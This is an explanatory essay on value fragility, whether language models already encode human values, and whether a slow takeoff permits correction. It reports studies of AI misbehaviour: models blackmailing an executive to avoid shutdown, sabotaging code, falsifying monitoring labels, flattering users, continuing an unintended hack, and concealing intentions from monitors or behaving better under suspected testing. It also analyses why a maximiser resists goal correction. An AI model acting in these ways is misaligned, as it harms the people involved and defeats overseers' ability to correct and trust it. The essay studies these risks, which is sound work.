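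A later review of Grace's essay argued that both sides of the debate had left too much unstated. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it depends on what changes and how the rest of the system responds. The same flawed description might be disastrous in a maximiser but tolerable in a quantilizer, or in a society that can keep correcting its AI systems. Whether a society can do that depends on the speed of takeoff. People who picture a maximiser taking over can therefore disagree about fragility with people who picture many limited systems, even if they agree about human values.

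A commenter had already observed that nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Cross and colleagues measure distance by how often $f$ and $g$ differ, and by that measure a spike at the worst state is tiny. One could instead measure the largest difference at any state. If this is at most $\varepsilon$, and $x_f$ and $x_g$ are the states that maximise $f$ and $g$, then

$$f(x_g) \ge g(x_g) - \varepsilon \ge g(x_f) - \varepsilon \ge f(x_f) - 2\varepsilon.$$

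Even unlimited optimisation of $g$ then leaves people at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off. If the railway agent were never wrong by more than 0.05, it could not prefer the crash. So values are extremely fragile by the first measure of error but not fragile at all by the second, the maximum error. Researchers can estimate the first by testing a sample of states. Unfortunately, bounding the second requires a guarantee about every state, including those no one has imagined.

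People's values also differ, which is a problem for a strong version of the claim. If every slight difference were disastrous, each person should expect a future optimised by someone else to be almost worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a momentum in discussions of AI risk towards regarding more and more agents, including humans, as "misaligned", meaning that one should not trust them to optimise the universe for their own considered values. He is not convinced that things are so bad. He suspects that small variations on one person would often reach the same values after reflection, and he would not be surprised if many other people's ideal futures turned out to be pretty great by his own standards.

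The boredom case removes a whole value that nearly everybody has, so you can accept it without accepting the strong version. Many differences between people are differences of weight, like counting happiness twice as heavily as beauty, and these may do little harm. Others are closer to omissions. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might fill the universe with minds that feel only pleasure, and someone who wrongly believes that uploads are conscious might fill it with uploads that feel nothing.

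Much also depends on how an agent combines its concerns. An AI whose main goal is paperclips might give a weight of 1% to human flourishing. If the value of each is proportional to the resources it receives, and a unit of resources produces as much of one as of the other, the AI puts everything into paperclips. If the value of each grows with the logarithm of its resources, the AI maximises

$$0.99 \log(\text{paperclip resources}) + 0.01 \log(\text{human resources}),$$

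and people get 1% of the total. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is a billion stars.

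## Do language models already contain the description?

Large language models may already contain most of the description of human values that this report has so far assumed designers would still have to write or find. Developers train these neural networks to predict text, using a large share of what people have published, including novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments about ethics.

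### Every goal is complex

Some writers doubted that complexity makes human values a special case before such models existed. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes the usual example of a simple goal, maximising paperclips, and asks what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper together, the machine is much less dangerous, because it has to leave some paper in the world and perhaps some people to use it. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help, because programmers would have to explain whether "like it" refers to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Petersen concludes that nobody can write out in advance a goal that is even slightly abstract, so a superintelligence would have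 to learn its final goal.

Petersen argues that people learn final goals all the time. This sounds paradoxical because a learner needs a standard of success, and that standard then seems to be the real goal. But someone who wants to be happy, for example, works out what that involves by looking for a coherent set of beliefs and desires. A machine that filled in its goals this way would be reasoning about what to want, so ethics could shape its goals. Coherence alone may not be enough to make those goals ethical, though. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

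Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) discusses a related objection by Richard Loosemore. In one thought experiment, programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that an AI that ignored so much context would have failed much easier tests long before. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Sotala agreed, and added that the complexity of human happiness is only one instance of the complexity of concepts in general. He was also impressed that a program with a modest task, such as telling valid English sentences from invalid ones, builds an internal picture of much of the world as a side effect. He still thought the complexity thesis was true, but found it much less intuitively compelling than before.

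The objection works against the view that an AI could master engineering and still not understand human happiness. It is weaker against worries about what the AI wants. Tests like Loosemore's would catch an AI that misunderstood its instructions, but an AI that understood them perfectly and wanted something else could pass every test.

### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it did what users meant instead of what they literally said.

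Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. An AI might understand them and still be useless as a guide, since it could lie or stay silent. Specifying them means having a function that anyone can consult about any outcome and that a designer could in principle connect to an optimiser. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing such a function for outcomes described in words, and that it was about as reliable as an average person.

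Barnett claimed that MIRI had presented specifying human values as a hard problem in addition to the problem of making an AI care about them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to find them incomprehensible. The evidence that MIRI presented specification this way is good. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he explained the flood by what Mickey had left out of the broom's objective function. Arbital named the complexity of value as a central difficulty in identifying the right values. In 2010 Yudkowsky repeated, with approval, someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

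Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. His argument was that getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and more dangerous when the thing is complex than when it is a single bit. Soares had long held that most of the alignment problem is aiming a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a small part.

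The two sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about how much that helps with alignment. One participant summarized Barnett's position as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. A critic answered that a program to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers can consult a model about a million plans and use its answers to train another model, which they can't do with a stranger. But the critic is right that giving an AI a good adviser doesn't make it follow the advice.

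### The Outcome Pump and its Regret Button

Both sides appealed to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a device called the Outcome Pump throws its user's elderly mother out of a burning building. In his 2024 note, Yudkowsky points out that the example isn't about an AI. The Outcome Pump is not sentient and accepts no instructions in English. Its user identifies the mother with a photograph and defines a score by her distance from the building's centre. Because the device understands nothing, the story isn't evidence that Yudkowsky expected AIs to misunderstand people.

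However, it does support Barnett's historical claim. The user fails because the wish needs more and more exceptions, until it becomes what Yudkowsky calls a "giant lookup table" of the user's judgements about every possible course of events. The user's problem is getting those judgements into the machine. With a language model, the user could replace the table with one line telling the pump to favour outcomes the model would rate as good.

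The story also suggests how that line could go wrong. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish carries an enormous penalty for outcomes in which someone presses it. The button is a short way to refer to the user's whole judgement, much like a call to a language model. As the building explodes, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them. This outcome scores very well because nobody presses the button. A planner that optimised for a language model's approval might likewise find plans that only look good to the model, or that tamper with it. As with any proxy, the more plans the planner considers, the more likely it is to choose one that the model has wrongly rated highly.

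Soares argued that a model may know you should call for help when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but that the hard part of specifying values is picking out concepts that remain worth pursuing when something very powerful pursues them. Barnett asked what people could do here that models couldn't. Soares answered that people can't pick out such concepts directly either, though careful people might do it through an indirect method such as coherent extrapolated volition. He predicted that the next models, if trained only on text up to 1990, would not invent such methods when asked what a superintelligent machine should do.

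Barnett thought it inconsistent to demand more than human-level judgement, because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the target as all the judgements that *you* would make. That is a fair reading of the essay. Even if the higher standard is new, it is probably right for an AI that optimises the whole world. Ordinary good judgement may be enough for an assistant that proposes a few plans and lets people choose.

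A year later, Barnett regretted the original wording and restated the point in terms of behaviour, saying that current models usually do what their users intend and seldom take instructions literally to the disastrous extremes imagined in older thought experiments.

Three claims need different evidence: that a model can state human values, that it acts on them in familiar situations, and that it would act on them in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 was strong evidence that models can state human values and fair evidence that they act on them in everyday use, but it provided very little evidence about how they would act in situations unlike any in their training.

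### A short document for a well-read reader

Language models reverse the order of events that VAuroch assumed. In sbenthall's design, programmers had to supply the record of humanity along with the goal. The developers of a language model first let it learn a rough record of humanity from text, then train it to behave in a particular way, and what they add at this second stage can be fairly short. They collect most of the text in bulk, without deciding which parts of human life matter, so they get something like $h$ without first solving the value problem.

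Anthropic's constitution for Claude runs to about 22,000 words. At six characters per word and eight bits per character, that comes to

$$22{,}000 \times 6 \times 8 \approx 1.06 \text{ million bits},$$

or about 130 kilobytes, which is nearly 6,000 times smaller than the human genome. A good predictor of English needs only about one bit per character, so a reader that already knows English well would get roughly 16 kilobytes of new information from it.

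No document of this length could explain human values to a reader that knew nothing about people. The constitution can work because its reader is a network $m$ that has learned from human text. Let $k$ be the constitution and $v$ the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. If some short procedure $F$ recovers the values from the two together, so that $F(m,k) = v$, then

$$C(v|m) \le C(k|m) + c,$$

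where $c$ is roughly the length of $F$. The values are as complex as ever, but most of the complexity is now in the network.

Much of the disagreement is about whether such an $F$ exists. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of daily conversations, so the company aims for "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". The phrase "good judgment" would mean nothing to a program that knew nothing about people. The constitution relies on what the network has learned about what good judgment is, what "harm" covers, and how to weigh honesty against kindness in a particular conversation. If the network's idea of honesty differed slightly from most people's, the word "honesty" would still fit both, and adding a definition would help only if the network understood the words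 in the definition as people do.

Claude's behaviour also shows the network's contribution. Anthropic had earlier identified more than 3,000 distinct values in 700,000 conversations with Claude. The 2026 study reduced these to four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour, and applied them to 300,000 conversations. The values Claude expresses vary by model and by the language of the conversation.

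A network that has read enough to describe a target briefly may be able to describe similar targets just as briefly. "What people value" and "what people approve of when they see it" call for the same response in nearly every training example. One bit is enough to distinguish them, but the training data may not contain it. In the debate over GPT-4, some of Barnett's critics considered this the real difficulty. An AI could find out which target its trainers were rewarding by producing something that only looks good and seeing whether they rate it highly. If they do, training favours the wrong target.

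### Contradictions and gaps in published specifications

When a specification depends so much on its reader, two competent readers may take it to mean different things. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which serving one value means sacrificing the other. In one request, someone who has to address a board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They also added versions in which the user leans towards one value, for a total of more than 410,000 requests.

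Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Different companies may want different behaviour, so five OpenAI models that share one published specification make a better test. Three AI judges read the whole specification and decided whether each answer complied with it. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models complied on 76% and all five failed on 1.1%. In 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, those figures were 18% and 5.1%.

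When all five models fail, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification is at fault, because five very different answers should include an acceptable one if one exists. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the models might share a weakness. The rates are also weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers designed every request to force a hard choice.

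Some of the faults are contradictions. OpenAI's specification requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to stay within safety limits. If someone asks for information that could help a researcher or a criminal, and the listed limits don't mention it, a model breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing. Other faults are gaps. When a user in danger asked how to make self-defence tools, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, so the specification doesn't distinguish a helpful refusal from a useless one.

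The judges often disagreed with one another as well. Over 5,000 answers, pairs of judges reached the same verdict 72% of the time on average. Given how often each judge found fault, chance alone would produce agreement about 52% of the time. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Fleiss' kappa, is therefore

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42,$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. In the notation above, the judges had the same $k$ but a different $m$, and arrived at a different $v$.

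*Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that people and training algorithms have a lot of discretion in ranking a model's answers when its principles conflict or leave something open. Some of a model's values therefore come from rankings that go beyond the published specification.

### Knowing better and acting badly

A model can identify the right answer and still not act on it. In a set of fictional tests, an AI with access to a company's email read that the company was about to shut it down and that one of the people responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed that person. One model wrote in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and called this an ethical grey area, but went ahead because a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal.

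*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes Claude's misbehaviour in tests largely to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In the tests it could act on its own, and it seemed to fall back on expectations of how an AI behaves that it had learned in pretraining, many of them probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A broad record of humanity includes villains as well as decent people, and a model trained on it can imitate either.

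The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
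| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of good conduct had little effect without the reasons. The advice conversations are the most interesting result because they are so different from the test. In them, the user is tempted to break a rule or evade oversight, and the AI only gives advice. What the AI learned still carried over to situations where it could act itself.

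Much of the improvement depended on the constitution. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Most of the 3 million tokens therefore added little to what was already in the constitution, the researchers' prompts and Claude itself.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

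After learning about the constitution in training, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model can learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values, which is close to the distinction MIRI had insisted on between knowing and caring.

A good test result can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

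### Unfamiliar situations

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published these results, Lindsey gave a less encouraging account of alignment training at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that the training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take.

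The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over from advice to a few staged temptations, but the most obvious method carries over badly. Lindsey describes what often happens across a much wider range of behaviour, which is a better guide to the real world. Checking will probably get harder too, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A future model that resorts to blackmail might not write down any reasoning about ethical grey areas.

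*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures by models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. The coaching differs from the rest because many people admire whistleblowers. Counting it as a failure requires deciding how far an AI should take sides on its own initiative, and human writing contains strong arguments either way.

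People have written about fraud and blackmail for thousands of years, so these topics are familiar to a model even when a particular test is new. People have written far less about how to treat a million copies of one mind, or who should own another galaxy, and they agree little about either question. A model's description of human values is therefore likely to be least complete for the decisions that only a very powerful AI would face.

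In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala suggests several reasons why an AI might extend human values differently from people.

- **Missing information.** Sotala once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who had long believed that people cry only as a strategy to win sympathy. The person was charming and socially successful, and discovered the mistake only when a partner broke down in tears. An AI could behave just as well on an equally wrong theory.
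- **Enforcement.** Many people may behave decently because others hold them to account. An AI that learned decent behaviour from them might drop it once nobody could stop it.
- **Different needs.** A commenter quoted by Sotala suggested that an AI might come to value cows as highly as people sooner than humans would, because it doesn't eat.

The cow example is awkward because some people would call that change moral progress. To say that an AI has extended human values *wrongly*, we need to know how people themselves ought to extend them.

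Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was more optimistic. He proposed that an AI taught human values thoroughly while its intelligence grows to the human level would very likely act on them once it reached that level. The everyday behaviour of language models gives his view some support, but it isn't evidence of how an AI would act after becoming much more intelligent than its teachers.

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, combines both attitudes. The author, who wrote the original version for colleagues at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned. Given a choice between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, evhub would probably pick Claude's, though it would be close. evhub nevertheless remains very worried about future models. The choice of Claude is a striking vote of confidence in where its values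 would lead, but nobody has run the extrapolation for either candidate.

### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives can be safe without resembling human ones, even in the concepts they use. They only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs (those that give the AI an opportunity to go rogue) that it actually receives. This is a lower standard than extending human values correctly to every new situation. If safety depended on that, the evidence so far would be worrying.

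A maximiser with a score $U$ needs $U$ to be close enough to human values for every outcome it could bring about. Carlsmith's standard requires only that

$$\text{the action } a(x) \text{ is safe for every } x \in D,$$

where $D$ is the set of dangerous inputs that the AI meets. An AI that never blackmails anyone because of some peculiar rule that no human has ever followed would meet this standard as well as one with a conscience. Developers can also make $D$ smaller by limiting what the AI has access to, whereas they can't make human values simpler.

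The standard is still strict for an AI that many people use. If the AI meets a million dangerous inputs and has a one in a million chance of acting unsafely on each, the chance that it never does so is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 37\%.$$

Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument leaves some standard worries unanswered. An AI with long-term aims might still look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules don't forbid, or fake good motives during training.

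Kutasov and colleagues chose to make Claude's motives more human-like. They hoped Claude's character would generalise as a healthy person's does, so some of their stories show an AI setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm. They are unsure whether this psychological content matters or any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well. If it does matter, the human example will be most useful to an AI that has to decide what is good in situations no rule covers. An AI that only has to leave such decisions to people needs a much shorter description, covering what it must never do and how to recognise when it is about to do it.

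## Would a slower takeoff allow errors to be corrected?

sbenthall's reply to the startup argument was that the demand for a full description is extreme only in a hard takeoff. In a slower one, people could fill in missing information while the AI was running, as computing capacity grew. sbenthall called this roughly business as usual for humanity, because powerful people and institutions have always acted on their current best theories and have sometimes corrected them. If this is right, the first description only has to be good enough to start with.

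In the comments on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, VAuroch asked how anyone would check for errors. Nobody would have a less flawed description to compare the first one with, because anyone who had one would already be using it. VAuroch accepted that some errors would be large and obvious, but argued that catching those would rarely, if ever, prevent a fate worse than death, and that many errors leading to extinction would still go unnoticed.

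This claim is a little too strong, because people can recognise a mistake without being able to produce a correct version. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. People can compare what an AI does with what they wanted, even if they could never have written that down, as long as they experience and understand the result.

A second AI is another source of comparison. A commenter in the same thread wanted many AIs with different backgrounds, mainly because a single one would hold too much power. Several AIs could also expose one another's errors, because when two disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose three AIs each give the wrong answer to 1% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in a million. But if they learned from the same text, they may share mistakes, and comparing them will reveal very little.

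For a correction to succeed, people have to notice the error and agree that it is one, the AI has to permit the change, and the change has to come before the damage is permanent. If each of these has a 90% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of a successful correction is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

so about a third of errors would survive. A slower takeoff directly improves only the chance of acting before the damage is permanent. It may also help people notice errors and agree about them, but it gives an AI no reason to accept a change that it would otherwise resist.

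### Noticing the error

In April 2025, OpenAI found and reversed an error within days. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Users complained, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version. VAuroch had overlooked the possibility that developers could return to an earlier, less flawed version.

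However, OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. The company later said that its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often enjoy flattery, so asking whether they liked the update was a poor way to find this error. People noticed the error because it was large, as VAuroch would have predicted. Restoring an old version also can't fix an omission that every version shares.

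Errors are harder to notice when an AI works through a long task and nobody reads each step. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Großmann quotes such reasoning from an agent in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside what people had intended, but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Without that note, it would have been much harder for investigators to tell whether the agent had acted deliberately or misunderstood.

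Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a study that Großmann cites, models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

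Good behaviour in a test is less informative when a model may suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't suspect and in none of the tests it does. If it suspects 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 5% of all tests. Since $0.95^{14} \approx 0.5$, researchers would need about 14 clean results to learn as much as they would from one clean result with a model that suspects nothing.

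Fixing one error can also make the next harder to detect. Großmann cites experiments in which training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning encouraged the model to conceal its intentions. Großmann also cites a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether an action will cause harm. The proof is less worrying than the experiments because it concerns the worst case, and a monitor can miss some harmful actions and still be very useful.

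### Agreeing that it is an error

People may see the same result and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Großmann warns against treating every bad outcome as evidence of misalignment. If an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, nobody could have objected by the standards and knowledge of the time. But if Transformers later caused severe harm, people might look back and call the AI misaligned.

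Großmann recommends judging an AI against a target fixed in advance, much as the law of negligence judges people by what they could have known when they acted. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it works less well for correcting a description. If only departures from the written target count as errors, an AI that follows a target that omits boredom makes no error. To find the omission, people have to look at the result in hindsight and decide that they don't want it, and they may not all agree.

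OpenAI could act quickly because excessive flattery was widely recognised as a fault and one company controlled the model. Many other cases are harder, such as the models that coached whistleblowers. If some of the people an AI serves admire such coaching and others object to it, they also need a way to decide whether to change the AI, and arguing about this uses up some of the time a slower takeoff provides.

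### Permitting the change

An AI that only tries to maximise a fixed objective function has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. Let $U$ be its present objective and $V$ the corrected one. Let $a_U$ be the plan that scores highest by $U$, and $a_V$ the plan that scores highest by $V$. By definition,

$$U(a_U) \ge U(a_V).$$

An AI that uses its present objective to evaluate a correction to that objective will never expect the new plan to be better, and will usually expect it to be worse. A paperclip maximiser would resist becoming a staple maximiser because the world would then contain fewer paperclips, even if it had no survival instinct or dislike of people. It would also have a reason to hide that it puts making paperclips above everything else, so an AI that doesn't want correction also makes errors harder to notice.

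Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. Developers who want an AI to follow instructions can try to give it this disposition directly, by ranking human control above every task. Another approach, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats their corrections as information.

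For example, an AI may think that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of −2, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. The AI does best by asking someone who knows what people want, which has an expected value of 6 because that person will approve the plan only if it is good.

The incentive to ask can disappear once the AI becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7. Asking a person who gives the wrong answer one time in twenty is worth only about 9.4, so the AI won't ask. Not asking is reasonable if the AI's confidence is justified. But if the AI is confident because it has misunderstood people, it won't ask them when it most needs correction.

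Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers Russell's approach an improvement but points out a further limit. The AI is uncertain about which utility function people have, but it assumes that a utility function is a good way to represent their values. If some human values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no amount of correction will lead this AI to the right answer, because that answer isn't among the possibilities it considers.

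#### The basin of attraction

Some writers expect a nearly aligned AI to look for its own errors and help fix them, as well as permit correction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system settles into the same state, as a marble placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If alignment has such a basin, the description designers give the AI at startup only has to be good enough to put it somewhere inside, and doesn't have to be perfect.

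*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a forum post, traces the idea to value learning, in which an AI treats finding out what people value as part of its goal. The post argues that a capable AI that started close enough to alignment might enter the basin even if nobody built it as a value learner. Such an AI could reason that it makes mistakes because its abilities are finite, and that its makers, who were limited in the same way, may have made mistakes when they designed its goals. It could then work out that it needed to learn human values, or find the suggestion in the published literature.

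According to the post, this process has three core requirements:

- **Willingness to change.** The AI has to accept that its present goals may be wrong by some standard other than those goals, and it has to remain willing to change until it is fully aligned.
- **Concern for people.** The AI has to understand that people want it to be aligned, which is fairly obvious, and it has to care.
- **Progress.** Repeated revisions have to bring the AI closer to human values without taking it out of the basin. This amounts to a large research project that draws on both engineering and the human sciences.

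The post argues from the meaning of the word "purpose" that an AI should care. Living things get their purposes from natural selection, and the things they make, such as a beaver's dam, inherit purposes from their makers. Any difference between an AI's goals and what its makers intended, or should have intended, is therefore a defect, like a hole in the dam. The post argues that AI systems should be "creatorish" rather than selfish. It warns that a language model may miss this step, because it learned from human writing and may think of itself as a human with interests of its own.

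An agent can know what it was made for and still not want to do it. By the post's definition, a person's purpose is to do whatever helps their genes spread, yet many people who understand natural selection still use contraception. An AI might likewise accept the analysis of "purpose" as a point about language and go on making paperclips. The post partly allows for this by saying that the AI must already be approximately aligned in order to care. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a well-meaning AI to repair its remaining faults, but a much weaker reason to expect that understanding its purpose would make an AI well-meaning.

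Nobody knows how wide the basin is either. In a simple model, the AI's error after each revision depends on its error before, because a more mistaken AI makes worse revisions:

$$e_{n+1} = \frac{e_n^2}{0.1}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI starting with an error of 0.09 gets down to about 0.02 after four revisions, while one starting at 0.11 reaches about 0.46. After one revision the errors are 0.081 and 0.121, so an observer who can only measure error roughly might not see that one AI is improving and the other is getting worse. Any basin has an edge between errors that shrink and errors that grow, and designers need to know which side their AI is on.

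There may also be other basins nearby. An AI that cares about what people *approve of* could revise its goals just as carefully as one that cares about what they value, and end up extremely good at winning approval. The post aims for roughly coherent extrapolated volition, and acknowledges that this may not pick out a single end point. It replies that the AI needs only a direction of improvement, though an AI could get stuck if that direction became ambiguous.

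### Acting in time

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single AI project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world quickly. In the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can take over most industries.

Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had seen a computer. The team was right about a great deal but never became dominant. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argues that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones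 usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Hanson adds that information now leaks easily between competitors, which lets them copy the best ideas. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. If AI develops as farming and industry did, many people will use and repair weak systems before anyone has a very powerful one, and the errors of a single system won't determine the whole outcome.

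Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's list of factors needed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools helped researchers write and communicate but left the researchers themselves much the same, whereas an AI that helps design the next AI makes the next researcher more capable.

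This effect may already be measurable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

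Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers to speed up. This suggests that useful secrets exist and that the company can keep at least some of them, which counts somewhat against Hanson's expectation that knowledge will spread. The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge how much time is left.

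Even a doubling is far from a hard takeoff, in which everything happens in days or weeks. OpenAI began reversing its update within a few days, and a company could still do that at this pace. Longer investigations are more of a problem. During METR's 11 weeks of work, Anthropic made about as much progress on well-defined tasks as it would previously have made in 22 weeks. If progress keeps accelerating, audits of the same length will describe increasingly outdated systems.

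Warnings may also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Well-informed people seem to have been surprised by a doubling, yet a plan that relies on a slow takeoff needs someone to notice when the takeoff stops being slow.

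AI could speed up the search for errors as well as the research that makes AI more capable. But METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike the task of checking whether a description of human values has left something out. If AI helps much more with well-defined work, the time available for correction will shrink faster than people get better at correcting errors.

#### Losing control slowly

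A slow takeoff can still end badly. One AI, or many, could gradually gain power until people can no longer overrule them. People may also come to depend on a flawed system. OpenAI was able to withdraw its update overnight because users lost very little by returning to the previous version. A country that had run its hospitals, courts and electricity grid on one AI for ten years could not replace it so easily, even if everybody agreed that it had a serious fault.

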